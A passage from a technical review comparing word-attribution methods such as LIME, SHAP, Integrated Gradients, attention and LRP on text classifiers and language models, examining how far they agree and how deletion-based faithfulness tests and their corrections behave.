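Random explanations average 0.517 on film reviews. They contain no information about the model, yet they score higher than sampled Shapley values, which take thousands of times as much computation. The gradient methods score nearly 0.7, which is less than 0.2 above the random baseline. The 2025 combined scores have no such baseline, so it is unknown how much of LIME's 0.88 a random explanation would also get.

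The studies reach opposite verdicts partly because they use different metrics. The 2020 average includes a test of faithfulness and has no equivalent of the robustness score that helps LIME in 2025. But the metrics can't be the whole explanation, because removing robustness from the 2025 average for DeBERTa-xlarge on film reviews still leaves LIME in first place, with 0.845 against SHAP's 0.728. The studies also have conflicting results for agreement with human rationales, which both measured.

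The way researchers combine a token's gradient values probably matters more for Input×Gradient. On tweets, its average in the 2020 study is 0.754 with the L2 norm and 0.307 with the mean. With the mean, it falls behind LIME on all three datasets, as it does in 2025. The opposite verdicts on this method could therefore result from a choice that the 2025 papers don't report. The human data could also explain part of LIME's advantage, since the experts' short rankings in 2025 suit a method that usually scores only a few words.

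Both averages also leave out how much computation each method needs, which the 2020 study reports separately. LIME took about 750 times as much computation as plain gradients to explain BERT's predictions on film reviews. A user with thousands of texts to explain might prefer gradients even if LIME scored slightly higher.

### Two later comparisons

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients, attention rollout and SHAP on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. It doesn't include LIME and evaluates the methods qualitatively, so it can't confirm or refute the 2025 ranking. It also defines faithfulness as whether the highlighted tokens "plausibly influence the model's prediction", which is close to a definition of plausibility.

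*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) challenges LIME's lead more directly. It proposes a version of LIME in which a language model rewrites the removed words so that the altered texts remain fluent. The paper compares this version with the standard methods on BERT-base, using 50 sentences each from SST-2 (film reviews), CoLA (a grammar test) and HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts).

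Their main measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a word people marked gets a higher score than one they didn't. A random ranking gives an area of 0.5.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

On the sentiment sentences, Integrated Gradients beats SHAP, which narrowly beats LIME. This is the reverse of their order for agreement in 2025. Mihaila and colleagues ran LIME with 30 random seeds and give an interval of ±0.003 for its SST-2 score. That interval covers LIME's sampling noise but not variation from the choice of sentences, and 50 sentences is a small sample.

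LIME's scores on the other two datasets are suspicious. It scores 0.255 on CoLA, which means it ranks the marked words far lower than chance would. Mihaila and colleagues attribute this to the broken sentences LIME produces by deleting words, but uninformative samples should give a score near 0.5. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745, which is higher than any method's score in the table.

LIME may have explained the wrong class. Its software explains class 1 by default, which in CoLA is "acceptable", but all 50 test sentences were unacceptable. A word that made a sentence ungrammatical would then get a negative score and fall to the bottom of the ranking. The same mistake on SST-2 would reverse the ranking for the negative sentences, which make up half the sample, and pull the average towards 0.5. LIME scored 0.510 there. Rerunning LIME on the predicted class for each sentence would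 show whether Integrated Gradients really agrees better with people on this task.

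## How far the methods agree with one another

Human-reasoning agreement compares a method's ranking of words with a human ranking. Comparing two methods' rankings with each other requires no annotators, but none of the four 2025 metrics does this. Earlier studies did, and found little agreement between methods on transformers. For DistilBERT, the average correlation between two methods' rankings was about 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether such low correlations are evidence against a method, particularly attention.

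### Three ways to compare two rankings

Suppose two methods rank the same five words of a review:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fantastic | fascinating |
| 2 | fascinating | fantastic |
| 3 | absolutely | delightful |
| 4 | delightful | absolutely |
| 5 | movie | movie |

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of words. If C is the number of pairs that both methods put in the same order, D the number they put in opposite orders and n the number of words, then

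τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Five words make ten pairs. A and B rank two of these pairs in opposite orders ("fantastic" and "fascinating", and "absolutely" and "delightful") and the other eight in the same order, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. For unrelated rankings τ averages 0, and for reversed rankings it is −1.

Top-k feature agreement is the fraction of the top k words that two methods share. With k = 3, A and B share "fantastic" and "fascinating", so their feature agreement is 2/3, or 0.67. Rank agreement counts a shared word only if it has the same rank in both lists. Neither does, so their rank agreement is 0.

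Two random rankings of five words would have, on average, a top-3 feature agreement of 0.6, a rank agreement of 0.2 and a Kendall's tau of 0. A and B are therefore well above chance by Kendall's tau, barely above it by feature agreement and below it by rank agreement.

### Measurements on DistilBERT and an LSTM

Neely and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau for two kinds of classifier, DistilBERT and a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads text in both directions). They trained three models of each kind on each of five datasets and explained each model's predictions on 500 test texts. Two datasets contain single texts (IMDB film reviews and SST-2 sentences), and the other three contain pairs of sentences or questions. An earlier workshop paper, *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), contains the same correlations, so the two papers count as one measurement.

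The researchers compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT scores words by how much the network's internal values differ from those for a reference input. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. They used attention rollout for DistilBERT and raw attention weights for the BiLSTM.

| Pair of methods | DistilBERT, IMDB | DistilBERT, SST-2 | BiLSTM, IMDB | BiLSTM, SST-2 |
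|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.126 | 0.136 | 0.201 | 0.133 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.182 | 0.051 | 0.219 | 0.109 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.105 | 0.286 | 0.654 | 0.497 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.143 | 0.050 | 0.733 | 0.868 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.109 | 0.042 | 0.702 | 0.806 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.550 | 0.499 | 0.941 | 0.971 |
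| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.483 | 0.451 | 0.859 | 0.873 |

Across all five datasets, the average tau between methods other than attention was 0.11 for DistilBERT and 0.43 for the BiLSTM. Both averages exclude the last two pairs in the table, whose calculations are closely related. A tau of 0.11 means that two methods put about 55 percent of word pairs in the same order, and 0.43 means about 71 percent.

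The transformer classified the film reviews more accurately than the BiLSTM (89.0 percent against 87.2 percent), so poor accuracy probably isn't the main cause of the lower agreement on the transformer. LIME's sampling noise probably isn't either, because LIME reached a tau of 0.65 with Integrated Gradients on the BiLSTM using the same number of altered copies.

Approximation error may explain part of the gap. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes Grad-SHAP as combining gradient-based scores from several points between a baseline and the text, which is close to what Integrated Gradients does. Yet the tau between the two methods on film reviews falls from 0.94 for the BiLSTM to 0.55 for DistilBERT. If two versions of nearly the same calculation differ that much, approximation error is probably lowering the other DistilBERT figures too.

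Kendall's tau also depends mostly on how the methods rank words that hardly matter. If two methods picked the same ten tokens of a 200-token review as the most important, in the same order, and ranked the other 190 independently, their tau would average only 0.10. The 0.105 for LIME and Integrated Gradients on film reviews is therefore compatible with complete agreement on the words a reader would look at. In an SST-2 sentence shown by Neely and colleagues, the heat maps look much alike and nearly all the methods highlight the word "technically", but the average tau is 0.01.

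### Agreement on the top words

If the methods disagreed only about irrelevant words, they should agree more on the highest-ranked words than on the full list. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists and then introduced top-k feature agreement and rank agreement in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-one of the data scientists had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable, and most judged disagreement by the top features, their order and their signs.

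Krishna and colleagues then trained an LSTM to sort news texts by topic and compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. They compared each method's top 11 words (k = 11), a quarter of the average text length. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. Random rankings of a 44-word text would score about 0.02, so the methods did better than chance but put different words at most of the top ranks. Feature agreement was higher for some pairs, such as 0.61 for plain gradients and Input×Gradient, compared with 0.25 expected by chance.

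In the same experiment, LIME's rank correlation with the other methods over all the words was between 0.4 and 0.6. A reader could describe these explanations as moderately similar or almost entirely different, depending on the measure.

Agreement also depends on the size of the units being scored. When Krishna and colleagues explained an image classifier, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions of each picture and had a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, another gradient method, scored individual pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

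The practitioners had no reliable way to settle such conflicts. In a separate survey, the researchers showed participants pairs of explanations for predictions of criminal reoffending and asked which one they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

### Different methods prefer different kinds of words

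Two methods might highlight different words in the same phrase, such as "the" and "ships" in "the ships". A word-by-word comparison counts this as disagreement. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, tested how often this happens. They used LIME, a variant of SHAP and four gradient methods to explain a DistilBERT model's predictions on 9,842 sentence pairs from e-SNLI.

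The methods fell into two groups by the kinds of words among their top four. Input×Gradient and two versions of Integrated Gradients formed one group, and about 10 percent of their top words were punctuation marks. LIME, SHAP and plain gradients formed the other, and their top words were closer to those chosen by human annotators. Kamp and colleagues compared every method in the first group with every method in the second, and with the human choices, on stop words (such as "the" and "of"), punctuation and parts of speech. They found significant differences in 25 of these 36 tests, and none between methods in the same group.

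The test statistics are oddly small for samples of nearly 40,000 words per method, and LIME and SHAP have a statistic of exactly 0 on all three measures. The researchers may have entered rounded percentages into the test instead of counts, in which case the number of significant results means little. The methods can still differ widely. Plain gradients selected the noun in 1,951 two-word phrases such as "the ships", but Input×Gradient selected the determiner ("the") in 899 of them.

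Some of this may come from how the researchers combined embedding values into word scores, a choice that strongly affected Input×Gradient in the 2020 study. Discarding negative scores didn't change how many words the plain-gradient method selected, so their scores for that method seem to be all positive. Input×Gradient values, by contrast, can cancel one another when combined.

Kamp and colleagues compared agreement on words with agreement on phrases, using a score that runs from 0.5 (no selected words in common) to 1 (identical selections). The average score for two methods was 0.61 on words and 0.69 on phrases. When the researchers shuffled each method's own scores to estimate chance agreement, the averages were about 0.58 for words and 0.66 for phrases. The methods beat chance by only about 0.03 in both cases, so the switch to phrases explains little of their disagreement. Phrases seem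 to improve agreement considerably when compared with random baselines of 0.54 for words and 0.57 for phrases, but those baselines assume four selected words per sentence. The selection rule behind the results often picked more, which makes chance matches more likely.

### Is attention an explanation?

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace used disagreement between methods as evidence against attention. As Neely and colleagues recount it, the argument has two premises:

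1. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank words much as other measures of importance do.
2. In LSTM classifiers, attention rankings correlate only weakly with those from Input×Gradient and from deleting one word at a time.

Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights don't explain a model's predictions. Other researchers then began to judge attention weights by how well they correlated with other explanation methods. One group changed how an LSTM learns so that its attention weights correlated better with Integrated Gradients, and presented this as progress towards faithful attention.

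Neely and colleagues argue that a weak correlation with another method counts against attention only if the other method is right, and no method has been established as a standard. On DistilBERT, attention rollout has an average tau of 0.17 with the other five methods, compared with 0.11 among those five, so any cut-off that excluded attention would exclude the rest as well.

They also question whether a single correct ranking exists. If two words together show that one sentence contradicts another, there may be no answer to which word matters more. Several rankings could then be equally faithful, and testing for agreement would make all but one look wrong.

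The reply is less convincing for the models that Jain and Wallace tested. On the BiLSTM, the other methods agree with one another at an average tau of 0.43, while attention agrees with them at only 0.18. LIME and Integrated Gradients reach 0.65 on film reviews, even though LIME alters the text and Integrated Gradients uses gradients. Such different methods are unlikely to agree this well by accident, so they probably reflect something in the model that its attention weights don't capture.

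Neely and colleagues tested whether learned attention weights matter by giving every word the same weight, a check they took from *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to Jain and Wallace. On film reviews, the BiLSTM was 87.4 percent accurate with equal weights and 87.2 percent with learned ones. If a classifier works just as well without its learned weights, they are unlikely to explain its predictions. On MNLI, one of the sentence-pair datasets, equal weights reduced DistilBERT's accuracy from 77.9 to 59.9 percent. The learned weights mattered there, but rollout still had a tau of at most 0.27 with any other method.

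Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked instead why anyone would use attention as an explanation when other methods are designed to measure the importance of inputs. This avoids the argument about correlation, but a user still has to choose among methods that disagree.

In 2021, Neely and colleagues recommended evaluating explanations with diagnostic tests, such as those of Atanasova and colleagues, instead of by agreement between methods. A year later they treated those tests as a possible addition and put more emphasis on having people check whether an explanation fits their intuition, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

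### What agreement and disagreement show

Two methods can rank the same words in opposite orders and both be right. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "excellent". Either word alone raises the probability of "positive" from 0.5 to 0.9, and having both raises it no further. The word "cast" adds 0.05 whichever other words are present.

| Word | Fall in probability when deleted | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
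| superb | 0 | 0.20 |
| excellent | 0 | 0.20 |
| cast | 0.05 | 0.05 |

"Cast" ranks first in one column and last in the other. Both columns are correct because, as with "not bad", deletion measures the effect of removing a single word, while SHAP divides the total rise among the words.

Disagreement is more worrying when two methods are meant to estimate the same quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their tau is only 0.11 for DistilBERT on film reviews. At least one of them must be a poor approximation, unless they differ mainly on words with scores near zero. Neely and colleagues conclude more cautiously that users can't assume the two are interchangeable.

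Kamp and colleagues defend agreement as a rough indicator of faithfulness. They appeal to reproducibility in science, where a finding is more likely to be correct if researchers confirm it by different means. They therefore suspect that Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients were among the less faithful methods in their study, since both rarely agreed with the others.

Agreement between methods counts as independent evidence only if the methods work in different ways, and Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that some correlate by design. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP agree far better than the two SHAP variants do, so a shared calculation seems to matter more than a shared goal. In Kamp and colleagues' study, the two methods that agreed most were LIME and SHAP, which both work by removing words. Adding more removal-based methods would produce a larger majority without adding independent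 evidence. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports a similar pattern for methods that score training documents instead of words. The rankings from gradient-based methods resemble those from methods that use second derivatives, but barely correlate with rankings based on embeddings.

Agreement also depends on the model, and is higher on the BiLSTM than on DistilBERT. LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient would all give the same scores if there were no joint effects to divide among the words. Stronger joint effects in DistilBERT may therefore explain the difference, though Neely and colleagues didn't measure them.

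Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, showed that training can change how well explanations agree. They penalized networks during training whenever plain gradients and Integrated Gradients gave different scores, which they expected to make the networks behave more like linear formulas. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87 to 96 percent. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which weren't part of the penalty, it rose from 56 to 79 percent. Accuracy fell somewhat, by less than two percentage points on another dataset. The explanation methods didn't change, so the higher agreement came from the networks. The researchers used only tabular data, and they note that more agreement doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable.

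### Decoder-only models

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures how well these methods' word rankings agree on a decoder-only model. Huang and Chan warn that score distributions can vary substantially between methods on such models, and that noise can build up over generation steps. *DMDIntel* (2026) lists the top tokens from SHAP and Integrated Gradients for Llama and Qwen models, but it covers only two sentences and compares the tokens with a reference list rather than with each other.

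The closest evidence is indirect. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), Admoni, Amir and colleagues had Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations of each answer. An attribution method then scored the words of the prompt for their influence on the answer and, separately, on each explanation. Explanations ranked higher when the two sets of scores matched more closely.

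Admoni and colleagues used LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients to rank five explanations for each of 10,880 questions. The two methods chose the same top explanation about 20 percent of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60 percent. The researchers call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five explanations would produce the same figures on average.

This doesn't prove that the methods disagree about words. The five explanations answer the same question and may be hard to separate, and LIME used 500 altered copies per text, so sampling noise could easily change their ranking. But the researchers also fine-tuned the models to write explanations that matched their answers better according to one method, and the improvement mostly did not appear when they measured it with the other.

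## Testing whether the scores reflect what the model uses

Software could explain a review by looking up its words in a sentiment dictionary that gives each word one score for "positive" and another for "negative". These scores can agree well with the words people pick as important, although the dictionary contains no information about the model. They can also do well on robustness and contrastivity, two of the other metrics that Mersha and colleagues used in 2025.

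Replacing "film" with "movie" gives perfect robustness if the dictionary scores both words 0, since no other word's score depends on them. The dictionary's compiler can also make contrastivity as high as they want by choosing the scores. If the words of "Fantastic, delightful, slow" have shares of 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01 for "positive" and 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99 for "negative", the KL divergence is 4.56, nearly five times LRP's best result. Only consistency is a problem, because the dictionary's explanations never differ between two retrained models, so every distance between them is 0 and the rank correlation is undefined.

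An agreement score of 0.6, a perfect robustness score and a contrastivity score of 0.9 give a combined score of 0.625, even if consistency counts as 0. For DeBERTa-xlarge on film reviews, this is higher than the recalculated scores of LRP, Integrated Gradients and attention.

To expose the dictionary, a researcher has to change something the model might use and compare the effect with the scores.

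### Deleting words and keeping words

Two common tests measure how far the model's output f falls after such a change. Comprehensiveness is the fall when a researcher removes the highest-scoring words, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain:

comprehensiveness = f(whole text) − f(text without the top words)

sufficiency = f(whole text) − f(top words alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Some researchers report 1 minus the fall for sufficiency, so that higher is better.

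The classifier from the "not bad" example gives the full text a 0.8 probability of being positive, "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1 and an empty text 0.5. With one top word, the results are:

| Top word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| bad | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |

"Not" is the better choice by both measures. SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient all rank it first, and they get the same result because these tests don't use the sizes of the scores.

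With a deletion curve, the researcher doesn't have to decide how many words count as "top". The researcher removes words in order of their scores, records the output after each step and calculates the area under the curve. A small area means that the output fell early. If "not" goes first, the output moves from 0.8 to 0.1 and then back up to 0.5, and the area is 0.375. If "bad" goes first, the area is 0.525. An insertion curve does the reverse, adding words to an empty text.

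Removing several words instead of one matters when some of them duplicate each other. In the earlier example, "superb" and "excellent" are interchangeable and "cast" adds 0.05. Scoring each word by deleting it alone ranks "cast" first, while SHAP ranks it last. The table gives the probability of "positive" as a researcher removes the words in each order.

| Words removed | Order: cast, superb, excellent | Order: superb, excellent, cast |
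|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Two | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Three | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The areas are 0.84 and 0.74, so the SHAP order scores better. If the researcher stops after one word, it scores worse, because removing "superb" changes nothing. A method that measures deletion directly can therefore do badly on a deletion curve, and which method scores better can depend on where the curve stops.

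### Deletion results for BERT

Atanasova and colleagues masked the highest-scoring words of each test text in steps of 10 percent, from none to all of them, and calculated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes, at each step. They summarized the results as the area under a curve. Their formula subtracts the performance after masking from the original performance, which would make a large area good, but their results table treats a small area as good. The numbers fit the table, because some areas for the LSTM on film reviews are above 45. Under the formula, that would be an average loss of more than 0.45, and a model whose F1 score starts at 0.567 could hardly have lost that much.

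These are their areas for BERT, where lower is better:

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 56.05 | 65.84 | 52.99 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
| Occlusion | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 |
| Input×Gradient, L2 norm | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| Input×Gradient, mean | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |

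The e-SNLI result for sampled Shapley values matches the random baseline down to the standard deviation, so it is probably a copying error.

On e-SNLI and tweets, gradients with the L2 norm did best, and LIME also beat random scores. On film reviews, no method clearly beat random scores. Masking the words that LIME ranked highest reduced BERT's performance less than masking random words, although LIME's result varied widely across the five trained models (standard deviation 13.7).

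The good results all seem to come from methods that never give negative scores. An L2 norm can't be negative, and plain gradients do almost as well with the mean (37.98 on e-SNLI) as with the L2 norm, which suggests that the software took absolute values before averaging. Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and Input×Gradient with the mean can all give negative scores. Their weaker results are strange, because masking only the words that support a label should lower performance faster than masking influential words of both kinds. Ranking every method's words by absolute score would show whether the signs caused the gap.

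The individual results clearly support the study's conclusion that faithfulness and agreement with people are separate properties. For BERT on e-SNLI, occlusion has an agreement score of 0.537, far above the 0.297 for random scores, but its deletion result is less than a point better than random. For the CNN on tweets, sampled Shapley values match people slightly better than Input×Gradient with the L2 norm (0.789 against 0.774) but do far worse in the deletion test, with an area of 64.72 against 35.86.

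Atanasova and colleagues also found that most methods were more faithful for the CNN than for the other architectures. But the CNN is less accurate than BERT on all three datasets, so its curve starts lower and the area under it is smaller regardless of the explanation.

### Why removing words can mislead

The output of 0.4 for "not" alone may reflect the word's meaning or, if the classifier was trained only on complete reviews, how unusual the input is. Suppose a classifier labels any broken text negative. Removing any words from a positive review then lowers the probability of "positive", so even random scores have high comprehensiveness. Removing words from a negative review doesn't lower the probability of "negative", so every explanation has low comprehensiveness.

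Comparing each method with random scores removes only part of this effect. If an explanation ranks verbs highly, masking its top words damages the grammar more than masking random words does, and the output may fall for that reason alone. BERT is trained on some text with missing words, because its pre-training hides about one word in eight behind a mask token. But fine-tuning on complete reviews adds no further examples of missing words, and a deletion curve continues until every word is removed.

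Zhao and Shan proposed a gentler test in 2024, which Huang and Chan describe and then correct. Instead of removing a fixed number of top words, software keeps or removes each token at random, with its score as the probability. If token i has the embedding xᵢ and a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, then

x′ᵢ = eᵢ × xᵢ, where eᵢ is 1 with probability sᵢ and 0 otherwise

A token with a score of 0.9 usually keeps its embedding, and one with a score of 0.1 usually has it replaced by zeros. The effect on the model is the Hellinger distance between its original probabilities p for the next token and the new probabilities p′:

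Δ = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√pⱼ − √p′ⱼ)² )

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Δ is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two distributions have no possible token in common. If Δ₀ is the distance after replacing every embedding with zeros, the two measures are

Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ(keep tokens with probability sᵢ)) / Δ₀

Soft-NC = Δ(remove tokens with probability sᵢ) / Δ₀

Soft-NS stands for normalized soft sufficiency and Soft-NC for normalized soft comprehensiveness. For both, higher is better.

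Soft-NC has no upper limit. For example, suppose an explanation of "not bad" scores "not" 1 and "bad" 0, and the only possible outputs are "positive" and "negative". Removing "not" moves the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.9, a distance of 0.54. Removing both words moves them only to 0.5 and 0.5, a distance of 0.23. Soft-NC is therefore 2.39. Soft-NS is 0, because "not" alone takes the output further from the original than an empty text does.

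### How many words each method keeps

The scores also determine how much text the model receives. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more tokens, so the model's output will usually be closer to the original. Huang and Chan demonstrated this problem on IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The methods they tested included Value Zeroing, which zeroes each token's internal values in turn and measures the effect. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with the similarity between queries and keys.

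| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores kept more than four times as many words as Integrated Gradients and got a higher Soft-NS, 0.132 against 0.089. The two tied on Soft-NC. The Soft-NS results largely follow the number of words kept, so they give little evidence about which words the methods chose.

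The correction gives every method the same expected share of retained words, π. For a text of m tokens, it raises all the scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals π:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Suppose method A scores four words 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and method B scores them 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, the squares of A's scores. Both rank the words identically, but A keeps 1.6 words on average and B only 0.88. Setting π = 0.4 requires α = 1 for A and α = 0.5 for B, which turns B's scores into A's, so the two methods get the same result.

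For comprehensiveness, the same transformed scores give the probability of removal, so π is the expected share of words removed. Huang and Chan repeated the calculation for every π from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, averaged the results over 15 random masks for each text and value of π, and took the area under the curve. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

The comparison did not include LIME, SHAP or LRP. The formula assumes scores between 0 and 1, so adding these methods would require deciding how to handle negative scores, as with contrastivity. Zeros are also a problem, because 0 raised to any positive power is still 0. If LIME gives nonzero scores to only ten words of a 200-word review, no choice of α can keep more than 5 percent of the text.

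### Results on Llama and Mistral after the correction

Huang and Chan ran their tests on two sentiment datasets (IMDb and SST-2), a set of yes-or-no questions about passages (BoolQ) and two text-generation datasets. The areas below are averages over all five datasets, and higher is better. The attention scores come from the last layer only. The last column gives the Llama comprehensiveness average without BoolQ.

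| Method | Sufficiency, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama, without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.502 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.567 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.542 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 | 0.552 |
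| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 | 0.568 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.550 |

All the methods beat random scores on sufficiency, and none clearly outperforms the others. The differences between the methods are small compared with their margin over random scores.

The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring. Integrated Gradients only ties with random scores with Mistral, and attention does worse than random scores with Llama. On SST-2 with Mistral, random scores have the best result, 0.466, against 0.435 for Integrated Gradients and 0.336 for attention. With the 70-billion-parameter instruct version of Llama, Integrated Gradients is well ahead of random scores on sufficiency (0.601 against 0.510) but behind them on comprehensiveness (0.366 against 0.377).

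Grad-ELLM has the highest average comprehensiveness for both of the smaller models, but for Llama this depends on BoolQ, where Grad-ELLM scores 2.398. Its other four scores are all below 0.8, and without BoolQ it falls behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. Scores above 1 occur when a partly masked text disturbs the output more than a fully masked one, as in the "not bad" example. For each dataset and model, the researchers also tuned how many layers Grad-ELLM combines, keeping the number that scored best, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. Integrated Gradients ran with 16 steps, fewer than its inventors recommend.

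The curves show a more serious problem than the averages do. On SST-2 with Llama, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the input kept about 50 to 65 percent of its words. Readers of an explanation look at the top few words, which are a much smaller share. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need the surrounding words to do the task at all, or that the methods may put the top words in the wrong order.

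Their ordinary deletion test, which removed 5 percent of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, gives a different ranking. Higher scores are better, and on film reviews with Llama, last-layer attention scored 0.257, the random baseline 0.177 and Integrated Gradients 0.169. The order was the same with Mistral. Attention is therefore clearly better than chance at finding words whose removal changes a film review's label, although its average comprehensiveness for Llama is below the random baseline.

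Results also depend on whether the attention weights can change after the masking. In a variant of the test, Huang and Chan froze these weights at their values for the original text, so that only the content of the masked tokens changed. With Llama, Grad-ELLM's average comprehensiveness then fell to 0.500, behind Integrated Gradients at 0.511 and attention at 0.516. With Mistral on SST-2, random scores again did better than both, scoring 1.031 against 0.779 and 0.711. Freezing the attention weights isolates one route by which a word can affect the output, but it puts the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

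The closest evidence for LRP comes from Tan and colleagues, who found that masking about two of AttnLRP's highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to change a Qwen3 model's wrong prediction. This evidence is weaker if masking a similar number of randomly chosen tokens would also change the prediction.

### A toolkit built on these tests

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package that runs many of these tests on text classifiers. The package covers eight methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and a variant of SHAP called Partition SHAP, but not LRP or attention. It measures faithfulness, plausibility and "complexity", which here means how widely an explanation spreads its scores over the words.

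The package's faithfulness tests include soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness, which Dhaini and colleagues chose because they consider it inaccurate to remove words completely. But the package dates from May 2025, before Huang and Chan's correction, so its soft scores may still depend on how many words each method keeps. It also includes the 2020 study's deletion area, which does remove words completely.

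In a demonstration on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa-base, DeepLIFT had the best overall faithfulness, particularly on the soft measures. SHAP agreed best with human rationales, and Integrated Gradients had the least complex explanations. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that users should choose a method according to the property they need most. That advice works only if each metric measures the property it is meant to measure. In 2020, no method clearly beat random scores for BERT on the collection these reviews come from, so DeepLIFT's lead should be checked against random scores, with the same number of words retained.

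The package can also have a Llama model describe the word scores in prose, and the developers tell the model not to offer reasons of its own. This makes the scores easier to read, but the description is unfaithful if the scores are.

### Tests with a known answer

In a deletion test, researchers infer what a model uses from how its output changes when the text is damaged. A researcher can avoid part of the problem of relying on damaged text by deciding in advance what the model will learn. Suppose she adds the invented word "zorvex" to many positive training reviews and trains a classifier. She then adds the word to negative reviews and keeps only those whose predicted label changes to "positive". For these reviews, a faithful explanation has to rank "zorvex" first. The sentiment dictionary fails this test because it has no entry for the word.

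The check on the label is essential because planting "zorvex" doesn't guarantee that the classifier learned to use it. If the classifier didn't, a low score for "zorvex" would be correct.

Loncour and colleagues ran a test of this kind with the names "John" and "James", and LRP passed it by giving a high score only to the name. LIME passed a similar but unplanned test when its scores showed that a classifier relied on "Posting".

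A single planted word makes an easy test. If the output depends on that word alone, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients should all give it nearly the whole score, because there is no joint effect to divide. The researcher could separate the methods by planting two words that change the label only when both are present. Removing either word would then undo the entire change, while SHAP would give each word half of that change. The test would establish which two words should rank first, but not how large their scores should be.

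Attention has no such guarantee. If the information from "zorvex" moves to another token in an early layer, averaged attention can highlight the wrong token, although rollout might trace part of that movement.

### Explaining a model with random weights

Another test is to replace a model's trained weights with random ones and explain the same text again. If the explanation stays the same, as it would if the scores came from a fixed dictionary of word scores, it can't depend on anything the model learned.

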